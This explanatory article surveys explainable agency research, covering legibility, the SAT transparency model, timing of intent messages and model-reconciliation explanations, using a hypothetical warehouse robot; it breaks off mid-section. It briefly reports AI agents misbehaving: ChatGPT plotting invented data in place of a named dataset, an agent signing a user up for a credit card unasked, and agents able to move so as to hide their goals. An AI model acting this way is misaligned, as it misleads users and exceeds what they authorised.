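# Explainable agency: how AI agents communicate their plans and preferences through text, interfaces, lights and motion

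## What explainable agency is

Explainable agency is an autonomous agent's ability to report its decisions and the reasons for them in terms people understand. An agent is a system that pursues goals over time by choosing actions, either in the physical world, as a robot does, or in software. Research on explainable agency comes largely from automated planning and human-robot interaction. It concerns collaborators, meaning people who work with or near an agent and adjust to what it does, even if they never give it instructions.

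In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot drives down a 12-metre aisle at one metre a second towards two shelves, A and B. A human colleague is pushing a loaded trolley towards the same shelves and wants to use whichever one the robot doesn't. If the robot keeps to the middle for the first eight metres, the colleague has four seconds left to pick a shelf and steer out of the way.

The robot's goal is shelf A. Its plan is the sequence of actions it intends to take to reach that goal, which is to drive to A, lift a crate and carry it to the packing table. Its preferences determine how it trades one outcome against another, and engineers often write them as a reward or cost function. Suppose the robot scores each route by its time in seconds, adds a penalty of five for each time it passes within a metre of a person, and picks the route with the lowest score. The 12-second route past the colleague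 scores 17 and a 15-second detour through the next aisle scores 15, so the robot takes the detour. With a penalty of two, the direct route scores 14 and the robot drives past the colleague. The colleague sees only whether the robot turns away or keeps coming. The goal, plan and preferences are all latent, meaning that they shape the robot's behaviour but an observer has to infer them.

To do so, the colleague relies on a mental model, a set of beliefs about the robot's goals, abilities and surroundings. People form such a model whether or not the agent helps. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, note that people tend to attribute mental states to robots, and that a user who gets no explanation makes one up, which may not reflect how the agent decided. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) similarly describes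 a person and a robot who each plan with their own internal model, with the person having no information about the robot's.

### The 2017 definition and its requirements

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, defined explainable agency as the general ability of autonomous agents to explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had a particular kind of agent in mind, one that searches for a plan, carries it out and revises it when events require. Such an agent, they argued, needs four abilities:

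- It can explain the choices it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it took. The warehouse robot would report that it compared the direct route with the detour and what each would have cost.
- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs, and relate them to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it should also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or describe what it would have done in other circumstances.
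- It can put all this in human concepts. The agent may compute in any formalism it likes, but it should speak of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

The agent needs three components to deliver these abilities. The first is content that supports explanation, including terms for the domain's objects and activities and a notation for the choices that came up, the selections the agent made and the criteria it used. The second is an episodic memory, which holds the states, actions and values the agent considered, a trace of what it did, and the anomalies that made it change course. The third is access to that memory. The agent must interpret a question, at least in restricted natural language, find the relevant records and report them comprehensibly. Langley and colleagues compare the stored records with the think-aloud protocols that psychologists collect from people solving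 problems. They knew of no system in 2017 that met all four requirements, although planners, execution monitors and question-answering software already existed separately.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) illustrates how a record becomes an answer. It pairs an explainer with a belief-desire-intention agent, a type of program that acts on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The agent interprets sensor data as logical statements, which become its beliefs. A new belief can trigger a plan that people wrote for the mission in advance. The explainer can access the sensor readings, the corresponding beliefs and the reason each plan started. If the warehouse robot worked this way and a supervisor asked why it had turned back, the explainer could trace the decision from a range reading, to the belief that a pallet blocked the aisle, to the rule that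 starts a detour when an aisle is blocked.

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) later shortened the definition of explainable agency to a system's ability to provide, on request, the reasons for its activities. He also recast the work as four tasks: generating explanatory content while deciding, storing it, retrieving it and communicating it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses these tasks to structure a method in which a robot compares pairs of plans and keeps the results in an episodic memory.

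In the same 2019 paper, Langley accepts an explanation only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. He rejects plausible rationalisations after the fact and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. This standard requires faithfulness, which means that an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. It doesn't depend on timing, since a robot can give a faithful explanation from its log an hour later, while a fluent reason given on the spot is unfaithful if it has no link to the robot's planner. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) are less strict about the underlying system. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, they count methods that translate a learned policy into language or pictures afterwards as one legitimate route to explainability, alongside agents that are understandable by design. An agent explained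 this way can still meet Langley's standard, but somebody has to check that the translation accurately reflects the policy.

### Reports after the task and signals during it

The 2017 paper focuses on agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no interaction and explain their actions afterwards. Its main example is a military robot that summarises its mission and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. Langley and colleagues considered this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, because the agent has to explain a long stretch of activity.

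The colleague with the trolley needs to know about shelf A within a few seconds and has no time to ask, so a debriefing at the end of the shift is useless to them. Much of the later research, and some from before 2017, deals with this situation, in which the agent shows its intent while the task is still running. The definition that Wallkötter and colleagues propose for robots and virtual characters fits such cases better than one based on requests. They define explainability as the ability to provide information about inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why the agent behaves as it does. Nobody has to ask, and the message need not contain a sentence. However, the agent has to decide when an explanation is worth giving, which the debriefing format leaves to the supervisor.

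### Explaining an agent and explaining a model's output

Most work on explainable AI aims to explain a model's output rather than an agent's behaviour. For example, when a neural network labels a photograph of a tomato as a dog, an engineer wants to know which features of the image produced the label. Anjomshoae and colleagues call this data-driven explanation because it relates one output to the input data. They contrast it with goal-driven explanation, which explains the behaviour of an agent or robot to a lay user. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* also distinguishes the fields by audience. Interpretable machine learning typically gives an expert insight into a learned model, while explainable agency covers a broader set of techniques and people, including end users, and calls for studies with human subjects.

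The same robot can need both kinds of explanation. Suppose the warehouse robot drives to B because its camera software misread the label on A. "I went to B because I took it for the shelf in my order" explains the action by a belief and a goal, which is all the colleague needs. The technician who has to prevent a repeat will want to know why the software misread the label. A list of influential pixels would help the technician, but it wouldn't help the colleague predict where the robot is heading next.

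### Legibility, predictability and explicability

Behaviour can be easy or hard to understand in several ways, and researchers have not settled on names for them. When Wallkötter and colleagues sorted 32 papers by the term in the title, they found transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability, often used to mean much the same thing. Three terms have definitions precise enough to build on.

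Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can infer the agent's goal from the start of its behaviour. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, illustrate it with an agent on a grid that cannot move backwards and has three possible destinations. One path reveals the destination with its first step. Another ends in the right place but is illegible, because its early steps could lead to any of the three. In the warehouse, a robot is legible if it heads towards A's side from the first metre, but not if it drives up the middle.

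Predictability is how closely behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish it from legibility with the example of a robot hand reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. People expect a direct reach, but for much of the way it could end at either object. A reach that bends away from the wrong object shows the goal early but departs from the expected path. They compare this to the way people make an effort to write legibly for others but fall back on habit in a diary. The two properties often coincide where only one goal is plausible. Where several are plausible, the more legible motion can be less predictable, as the experiments of Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed. If the colleague already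 knows that the robot is heading for A, the swerve that would have helped a newcomer just looks odd.

Explicability is how closely an agent's plan matches the plan a person would expect given their mental model of the agent. That model may be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that avoids the short path to a known goal because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The choice is sensible, but an observer who does not know about the arm sees a pointless detour. The warehouse robot might likewise carry a mast too tall to pass under a beam across the aisle. If the colleague had known about the mast, the same detour would have been explicable.

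Explicability and predictability overlap, since both compare behaviour with an expectation, but they come from different problems. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that for simple movement through space, a designer can reasonably assume that everyone expects short paths, and so doesn't need to model the observer's beliefs in detail. In planning whole tasks, people's expectations differ widely and the designer has to find out what they are. They also use predictability in a narrower sense, for plans whose opening steps leave few ways to finish. In that sense, a known goal with several equally short routes gives several explicable plans, of which perhaps only one is predictable. Conversely, once the robot with the mast has entered the next aisle, the colleague may be able to tell exactly how it will continue and still find the whole trip strange.

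*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats behaviour that matches the user's expectations as explainable in itself, without added explanation. But the expected plan is sometimes impossible, for example when a robot does not fit under a beam. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that communication is then the only way to reach common ground. They also show that an agent can use the same model of its observer to choose movements that reveal its goal or movements that hide it.

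### Three phases of an explanation

Anjomshoae and colleagues, following earlier work, divide explanation into three phases. In generation, the agent derives a justification for an action or result from what drives its decisions, such as its goals. Communication determines what the user receives and in what form. Reception concerns how well the user understands it. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) organises its research agenda for explainable agency by the same phases, and lists linking an agent's internal mechanism to its explanation module as an open problem in generation.

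An explanation can fail in any one phase while the others work. The warehouse robot may generate the correct content, "I am taking A, so B is free", and communicate it by lighting a green lamp on the side nearer to B. If the colleague reads green as "this is the side I am going to", the explanation has failed in reception, and improving the planner will not fix it. Faithfulness can fail earlier, when the content no longer reflects the planner's decision.

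Reception also covers what people do with an explanation. Researchers often measure trust, and Wallkötter and colleagues found that they usually use questionnaires. A high trust score is desirable only if the agent is reliable. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on an agent and how reliable it is. If the robot's lamp is right nine times out of ten, a colleague who never looks up to check the robot relies on the lamp too much, while one who always waits for the robot to stop makes no use of it.

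### Task actions, communicative actions and side channels

Communication takes up an agent's time and hardware, so it helps to treat a message as an action. Wallkötter and colleagues distinguish task-oriented actions, which serve a goal such as sorting objects, from communication-oriented ones, such as asking a question or pointing. Treating messages as actions goes back to speech act theory in the philosophy of language, which treats an utterance as something a speaker does to change the hearer's mind. An agent's communicative action aims to change what a person knows about the agent. It can come before, during or after the task action it explains.

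A single movement can both perform a task and communicate. When the warehouse robot extends its arm to shelf A in a curve that keeps well clear of B, the reach fetches the crate and shows the colleague which shelf is taken. Lighting a lamp on the robot's left side is purely a communicative action. Some task actions also inform people as a by-product. In *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a simulated search-and-rescue robot opens a door to get through, and anyone watching learns that the door was unlocked. The planner weighs such by-products against explicit messages, each of which carries a penalty.

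Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as explaining. Anjomshoae and colleagues require an explicit communicative action, such as a message in natural language, an image on a screen or an expressive light, so they left papers on merely explicable robots out of their review. Wallkötter and colleagues also include movements that an agent alters to make them more communicative. The narrower definition separates explanation from behaviour that needs no explanation, but it also excludes the curved reach. Since the colleague may learn as much from the reach as from the lamp, the broader definition is more useful to anyone who has to choose between them.

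A side channel is a channel that the agent uses only to communicate, not to do its task. (In computer security, the term means an unintended leak of information.) The lamp, a loudspeaker and a screen showing the robot's route are all side channels. The arm in its curved reach is not, because the robot needs the arm for the crate. A message's modality is the form it takes, such as text, speech, a display, a light or a movement. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sorts modalities by the sense they address, mainly sight, hearing and touch. The same modality can be used in a side channel or outside one. Stopping to point at shelf A and reaching in a curve both communicate by movement, but only the pointing is a side channel, because it does not advance the robot's task.

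## Deciding why, what and when to explain

The purpose of an explanation determines its content and timing, so an engineer has to settle the purpose first. In the hypothetical warehouse, the message "I am taking A" helps the colleague with the trolley, who needs to know which shelf the robot is taking. Even if it is true, the message doesn't help a supervisor who is deciding whether the robot can work unattended at night and needs to know how often it fails, or a technician who needs the sensor record of the last failure.

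### The motives researchers give

Anjomshoae and colleagues counted the purposes that researchers state for explainable agents and robots. They searched IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, the ACM library and Google Scholar, collected 303 papers and kept 62. To qualify, a paper had to meet seven conditions:

- It dated from 2008 to 2018.
- It was relevant to explainable AI.
- It made a direct contribution, such as a model or an implementation, rather than surveying other work.
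- Its text was accessible through one of the search portals.
- It dealt with agents or robots that pursue goals. Agents that learn from data qualified, but work on interpreting a model's output did not.
- It was the complete version, if a study had appeared more than once.
- The agent explained itself through an explicit communicative action.

The review lists the 62 papers under seven motives, and a paper can have more than one. The counts below are tallied from that list, with duplicates removed (one paper appears twice under trust and another twice under collaboration).

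| Motive | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 28 | Show users how the system works inside |
| Trust | 22 | Increase users' confidence in the system |
| Collaboration | 16 | Make a team of people and agents more efficient |
| Intent communication | 12 | Make the agent's goals and intentions understandable |
| Control | 8 | Help people decide how much autonomy to grant |
| Education | 4 | Let users learn something from the system |
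| Debugging | 3 | Notify users of defects |

These add up to 93 entries, an average of one and a half motives per paper. Transparency and trust overlap most often. Of the 22 papers motivated by trust, 11 are also motivated by transparency. Anjomshoae and colleagues explain this overlap by suggesting that users gain confidence in a system when they understand its reasoning. That is often true of a good system, but understanding how a poor one works gives users reason to trust it less.

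Text was the most common form, at 47%. Visualisations such as graphs and images made up 21%, logs 11%, expressive motion 11%, expressive lights 7% and speech 3%. The review also sorts the papers by what their explanations contained. In 26 papers the agent explained the reasoning behind a decision, and in another 10 it traced the underlying cause in more detail. Thirteen papers used explanations to teach people concepts that the agent had learned, and in nine the agent listed the operations it carried out. The remaining four gave explanations that did not necessarily follow the agent's actual reasoning. Only 10% of papers adapted the explanation to the user, and a further 6% adapted it to both the user and the context.

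There is much less evidence that any of this worked. Of the papers, 59% included a user study, 9% used a computed measure, and 32% had no evaluation. Anjomshoae and colleagues also had at least two reviewers grade each paper. The reviewers rated the motivation good in 40 papers, but they rated the results good in only 12 and poor in 27.

The table of motives therefore records what researchers hoped to achieve. A paper can be listed under trust without having measured it, and a motive can be common because it is easy to put in an introduction. The review also can't show how often robots make themselves understood just by moving, because it was meant to exclude such work. Its 62 papers do, however, include a study of how a robot's motion affects collaboration.

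Later reviews have paid more attention to methods and applications than to motives. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) found that research in 2016 concentrated on collaborative tasks, navigation and healthcare, and had spread to other domains by 2020. They attribute the growth partly to government initiatives, such as the right to explanation associated with the European Union's data protection law. They also cite Hase and Bansal, who studied whether explanations help users predict what an agent will do and found that the explanations users considered good were not the same as the ones that helped. A team that builds explanations for collaboration therefore can't rely on satisfaction ratings.

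*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviews 22 papers, selected from 803 search results by date, relevance and quality. Only half proposed a way to evaluate the explanations, even though the quality filter favored papers that did. By calculation from the review's tables, 14 used text alone and 18 tested their method only in simulation. Sixteen of the systems explain in response to a question and 11 explain in real time, but only two explain in real time without waiting for a question, which is what the colleague in the aisle needs.

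### Turning a motive into a requirement

Engineers can use a motive for explaining once it specifies what the agent has to report. If the motive is transparency, the agent has to report its reasons, such as why the warehouse robot took the detour.

When an agent gives its reasons, people can also correct it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that bases a plan on three constraints. The operator knows from information the agent lacks, such as an intelligence report, that one of them doesn't matter. If the agent lists its constraints, the operator can tell it to ignore that one and plan again. Otherwise the operator may never realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be. Suppose the warehouse robot avoids an aisle because of a spill someone logged in the morning. A supervisor who knows the floor is dry can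 cancel the restriction, but only if the robot mentions the spill.

People collaborating with an agent mainly need to know its next action, early enough to adjust their own. The colleague can choose a shelf without knowing why the robot prefers A. Communicating intent requires much the same information, and four of the 12 papers that list it as a motive also list collaboration. But the audience for intent is often wider. A visitor crossing the aisle needs to know where the robot is heading, even though they share no task with it.

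Trust requires evidence of reliability as well as reasons, because an agent can give a coherent reason for a bad decision. Lee and See (2004), whose work informs the model in the next part, identified an agent's purpose, process and performance as three things that affect how people calibrate their trust in it. Lee later proposed that a system should display all three along with its performance history, simplified so that it doesn't overwhelm the operator. The warehouse robot might report that it read 980 of the last 1,000 shelf labels correctly (both figures are invented), but that the label in front of it is scratched. The supervisor can use the history to judge how much to rely on the robot in general and the warning to decide when to check.

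The less common motives for explaining have their own requirements. A person deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent needs to know where it is likely to fail and which decisions they can still override. A technician debugging the agent needs a detailed trace. An explanation used for education has to improve the learner's understanding. One educational application is a virtual firefighting exercise for training crisis managers. Sado and colleagues point out that people in a crisis often make false assumptions about what others know or intend. In training, an agent that reveals its actual beliefs and goals can show trainees where they misjudged it.

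### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, introduced a model that many designers use to sort this content. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the situation, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, specifies what an agent should disclose to support each of these:

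- **Level 1, current actions and plans.** The agent reports its state, goals, intentions and plans. The warehouse robot reports that it is driving to A to fetch a crate.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** The agent reports why it is acting this way, including the constraints and opportunities it considered. The robot adds that it is taking the next aisle because the direct route passes too close to a person.
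- **Level 3, predicted outcomes.** The agent reports what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. The robot estimates that it will arrive in 15 seconds and that there is a one in ten chance that the crate is missing.

In Endsley's account, each stage of awareness builds on the one before it, but the SAT levels are independent. A designer can show an arrival time without the reasoning behind the route, and so can choose levels to suit the motive for explaining. Collaboration requires the plan and often the arrival time, transparency requires the reasoning, and trust depends heavily on the predictions and their uncertainty.

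The model specifies what to disclose, but whether people benefit is a question for experiments. In the most detailed of those that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) simulated an infantry squad with a robotic mule that carried supplies to a rally point. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person completed the mission with four versions of the display, in an order that varied between participants:

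1. The basic version showed the robot's surroundings, location, resources and goal, as well as what it believed its squad mates were doing.
2. Another added the main motivation behind its current actions, such as saving time or resources.
3. Another added predictions, including future resource use and the time to the destination.
4. The fullest version also marked the robot's uncertainty with halos around the icons.

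Participants answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. They understood the robot's reasons better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at the robot's motivation. They also predicted its future state better than with either of the simpler displays. Neither their knowledge of its current state nor their workload differed between displays. Trust ratings were highest when the display included predictions but not uncertainty. Adding uncertainty didn't improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

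Surprisingly, participants understood the robot's reasons better once they could see its predictions, even though the display already showed its motivation. Perhaps a motivation such as "save time" is meaningful only alongside an estimate of how much time the robot will save. The choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores and 10% of the variation in trust ratings. The trust ratings also can't show whether people relied on the robot at the right moments.

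Other experiments had different results on whether extra information slows operators' decisions and increases their workload. Mercado and colleagues (2016) varied how much an intelligent planning agent disclosed to operators. When it disclosed more, the operators performed better and trusted it more, without slower decisions or a higher workload. Helldin and colleagues (2014) tested an automated system that classified targets. When it showed its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, operators classified more targets correctly and trusted it more, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose.

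Both experiments found gains in performance and trust, but they differed on how much effort those gains required. The form of the information may explain part of the difference. Weighing a sensor's accuracy against one's own judgement takes an extra step, whereas the mule's display used icons that the designers had tested with users to make them readable at a glance. But the experiments also used different tasks, so they can't isolate that cause. A designer should measure decision time and workload for the actual display rather than assume that the information adds to neither.

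Showing an agent's uncertainty has also had mixed results. It brought no extra benefit on the mule's display, but several other studies found that teams perform better when people know how uncertain the agent is. It can also increase trust in a less reliable system, because people learn that the system can detect its own limits. An uncertainty marker is most likely to help if it changes what someone does. If the warehouse robot signals low confidence that it has the right crate, the packer can check the label before sealing the box. A halo around a distant pallet adds clutter if nobody has to act on it.

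Even a helpful agent can leave its operator too little engaged. RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots for a single operator, reduced the operator's perceived workload and improved performance. But when researchers gave it a high degree of autonomy, people became complacent and tended to accept its decisions without enough scrutiny. A highly reliable agent encourages this complacency, and the operator may then miss its occasional mistakes. Low workload is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, because it can also mean that the operator has stopped checking the agent's decisions.

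### Before, during and after the action

The operators in these experiments could consult a display throughout a mission, but the colleague with the trolley has only a few seconds, so the same information can be useful or worthless depending on when it arrives.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, organised the questions people have about an agent by the stage of the task. They were writing about software agents that use language models to browse the web, run code and make purchases, and they drew on their own experience of building them. They list twelve challenges, of which five concern what the agent should convey to its user:

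- **What can the agent do?** Users need to know this before they delegate a task. In one example, ChatGPT plotted invented data instead of the public dataset that the user had named. It was able to browse the web, but not from the command line where it was running its code, and the user had no way of knowing that.
- **What is the agent about to do?** The agent should ask for permission before an action that is expensive, irreversible or possibly contrary to the user's preferences. An agent that clears disk space, for instance, should show the user which files it intends to delete.
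- **What is the agent currently doing?** Users need to notice trouble while they can still intervene. A shopping agent may start with a sensible plan and then find that the cheapest shop won't ship for a month.
- **Were there any side effects?** An agent that books a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a discount. It can report minor changes afterwards, but the user may need to hear about serious ones in advance.
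- **Was the goal achieved?** A finished literature review may look complete while missing important papers. The user needs to see the sources and steps behind it in order to check.

Three more challenges concern information the user gives the agent: what it should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time. The last four apply throughout, as the agent has to help people verify its behaviour, behave consistently, choose a suitable level of detail and decide which past interactions are relevant. These challenges interact. For example, if an agent mistook a business trip for a holiday, a clear preview of the itinerary would expose the mistake before the agent booked anything, whereas a report afterwards could only explain why it had booked the wrong hotel.

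More frequent messages don't solve the timing problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that manages social media accounts and notifies its user of every draft, schedule change and trend. Among dozens of updates, the user misses the important one about a post the agent has moved to the same time as a sensitive industry event. To avoid this, the agent can be brief about steps the user expects and give more detail about surprising ones. To do so, it must estimate what the user expects, which is much harder than sending every update.

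An agent can also watch for surprises of its own. Sado and colleagues describe agents that compare each new observation with what their plan predicted. When the two differ, the agent looks for an explanation, such as a hidden factor in its surroundings, and may choose a new goal. The mismatch is a convenient trigger for a message because the agent detects it anyway, but people may be surprised by different things. If a pallet blocks the warehouse robot's route, the robot's plan fails, but the worker who put the pallet there expects the detour. And a route that goes exactly to plan can baffle someone who doesn't know about the robot's tall mast.

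*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* combines decisions about content, timing and modality in a single design space with three dimensions. The first is the level of transparency, again in three steps based on Endsley's work. The second is the level of task abstraction, which is operational for messages about immediate actions, tactical for short sequences of actions and strategic for broader goals. The third is modality, which is sight, hearing or touch. Each dimension has three options, so there are 27 combinations.

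Three scenarios show how a designer might use the space. A delivery drone beeps as it descends, an operational message that tells people nearby its current state. An industrial robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when it has nearly finished aligning a drill and is ready for the next phase. This tactical message works in a noisy workshop. An automated car proposes taking the motorway to the airport, but its driver prefers city streets. Before they leave, the car projects both routes onto the road with their times and costs. This strategic message comes while the driver can still choose freely. If the car showed the same comparison on the motorway, it would mostly be justifying a choice the driver could no longer easily change.

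Abstraction, which the paper labels the "when" of communication, describes how far ahead the content reaches. A robot can announce a strategic goal at any moment. The paper separately recommends providing level 1 information in real time and holding level 3 information until people have a lull in their work. It also recommends fuller explanations during planning or when uncertainty is high, and short cues during execution. People who know a task well can often infer the agent's intent from its current state, while newcomers need reasons and predictions. These recommendations come from earlier research, the scenarios and some pilot deployments. The paper does not report an experiment that varies timing.

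The advice on lulls also depends on how a designer numbers the levels. The original SAT model puts an agent's plans and intentions at level 1. The 2025 design space puts planned actions at level 3 and reserves level 1 for current states, such as sensor readings, so the robot's message that it will stop at A is level 1 in the first scheme but level 3 in the second. A designer who took the 2025 advice literally would hold that message until the colleague had a quiet moment, and the two might already have met at the shelf by then. A better rule, from the same paper, is to time messages to the user's decision window, the period in which the information can still affect what they do.

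A designer can estimate that window by starting from the moment when the person must have finished adjusting, then subtracting the time they need to notice and understand the message and the time they need to act. The result is the latest useful time to start the message. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the shelves after 12 seconds, and the colleague needs two seconds to take in "I am going to A" and four to steer the trolley. The robot has to start the message within six seconds, or within three if it adds a reason that takes another three seconds to understand.

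A message can also be sent too early, because the plan may still change and make it wrong. If the packing table can change the robot's order until the fourth second, the robot can wait until the order is final and still deliver the short message in time, but not the long one. It should therefore announce only the shelf and keep the reason on record for anyone who asks later.

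## Explaining a plan by correcting what the listener believes

When someone asks why an agent chose its plan, the agent has to decide which facts to give. It could justify the plan from its own model, meaning everything it takes to be true about its surroundings, its actions and its goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the model well, but someone with different beliefs can follow every step and still think the plan is a mistake. The paper proposes model reconciliation, in which the agent corrects the person's mental model until the plan looks best to them as well.

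Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the packing table through aisles 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 10 and 14 metres long (all figures in this example are invented). It takes aisle 3. The colleague expects the shortest route, but doesn't know five facts:

1. Aisle 1 is closed.
2. Aisle 2 is closed.
3. The robot's charger has moved.
4. A 9-metre ramp to the packing table has opened.
5. The robot cannot climb ramps.

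The route the colleague expects is closed, so the robot can't take it. The robot can instead tell the colleague about the two closures, which leaves aisle 3 as the shortest open route the colleague knows of. It doesn't have to mention the charger.

### The formal problem

Let R be the agent's model and H the person's mental model of the same task. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan doesn't work in M. The cost of the cheapest plan in M is best(M). The agent starts with a plan that is cheapest in its own model, so C(π, R) = best(R). It needs a set of corrections E that turns H into a new model H′ in which

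C(π, H′) = best(H′).

Before the explanation, the colleague thinks the robot's route costs 14 and the best route costs 8. After hearing about both closures, the colleague thinks both cost 14. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete when the two costs match, even if many differences remain between the robot's model and the colleague's. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) defines the task more generally as making the two models agree on some property of the decision, such as whether the plan has the lowest cost.

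To compare the models, a program turns each one into a set of features. A feature is one fact about the starting situation or the goal, or one precondition, effect or cost of an action. For example, only the colleague's set contains "aisle 1 is open at the start", and only the robot's contains "driving up the ramp requires climbing gear". Each correction to the person's model adds a feature that the agent's model has or removes one that it lacks, so an explanation can only move the person's model towards the agent's. The charger's move strictly takes two corrections, one to remove the old location and one to add the new one, but the example counts it as one fact.

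### Searching for the corrections

Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which differ in how much they tell the listener.

| Explanation | Content | In the aisle example | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | Nothing, because both models agree about aisle 3 | 0 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan look best | Both closures | 2 |
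| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan look best and that no remaining difference can undo | Both closures, and the robot cannot climb ramps | 3 |
| Model patch | Every difference | All five facts | 5 |

The two-fact explanation fails if the colleague later hears about the ramp, because they would then know of a 9-metre route and wonder why the robot is driving 14 metres. If they already know that the robot cannot climb ramps, hearing about the ramp won't make them question the longer route.

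The search for a minimally complete explanation has four steps:

1. Start with the person's model and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and find its cheapest plan.
3. If the agent's plan costs the same, stop and return the corrections.
4. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference too, and go back to step 2.

The search tests smaller sets of corrections first, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. In the warehouse, aisle 1 looks best in the uncorrected model. No single correction is enough, since closing aisle 1 makes aisle 2 look best and the other four corrections leave aisle 1 open. Of the ten possible pairs, only the one that closes both aisles works. The search therefore tests at most 16 of the 32 possible models. It can test fewer by considering only corrections that concern the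 agent's plan or the plan that currently looks best. It then closes aisle 1, finds that aisle 2 looks best, closes that too, and finishes after testing three models.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation instead starts from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the person can safely go without. If the robot leaves out either closure, or its inability to climb, another route looks better to the person, so the search rules out any set that contains one of these three facts. The robot can leave out the charger and the ramp, separately or together, so the other three facts form the explanation.

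The shorter explanation is part of the longer one in this example, but not always. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan has no separate step for that. To a person who knows none of this, the tuck looks unnecessary. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if they then learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step. The minimally monotonic explanation consists of two other corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, and omits the original one.

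These searches can be slow, because every test requires solving a planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, finding the smallest complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The share of differences that the explanation must include also varies. In four problems with a simulated rover, it needed only one or two of ten, but in four delivery problems it needed four or five out of five. Finding the smallest explanation is also hard in logical versions of the task. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) notes that even with a single set of beliefs, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

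A faster version of the search runs three checks on each model instead of finding its optimal plan. The agent's plan must work, every action in it must contribute something, and either the plan must have improved or the plan the person first expected must have failed. The warehouse robot would then stop after "aisle 1 is closed", because that rules out the expected route, but the colleague would still wonder about aisle 2.

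### Answering "why not aisle 2?"

People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. A contrastive explanation answers this question, and the alternative the person has in mind is called the foil. A complete explanation makes the plan look at least as good as any other, so it covers every foil at once, but it can include more than the person wants to hear.

If the colleague names a foil, the robot only has to address that one. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the answer as the smallest set of corrections for which C(π, H′) ≤ C(f, H′) for every foil f that the person has raised. For "why not aisle 2?", it is enough to say that aisle 2 is closed. Aisle 1 may still look better to the colleague, who can then ask about it. The robot can also learn from the question, because someone who asks about aisle 2 rather than the shorter aisle 1 may already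 know that aisle 1 is closed.

Sometimes the foil would work but is less efficient. The book describes a method by Krarup and colleagues in which the planner finds a plan that contains the action the person asked about and shows that it is less efficient than the original plan. If aisle 2 were open but crowded, the robot could show how long it would take to get through. The person could then compare the two plans, although one slow plan through aisle 2 doesn't prove that every plan using it is worse.

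### What people did with these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title as the first paper, reports two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, but its human commander outside has one from before the disaster.

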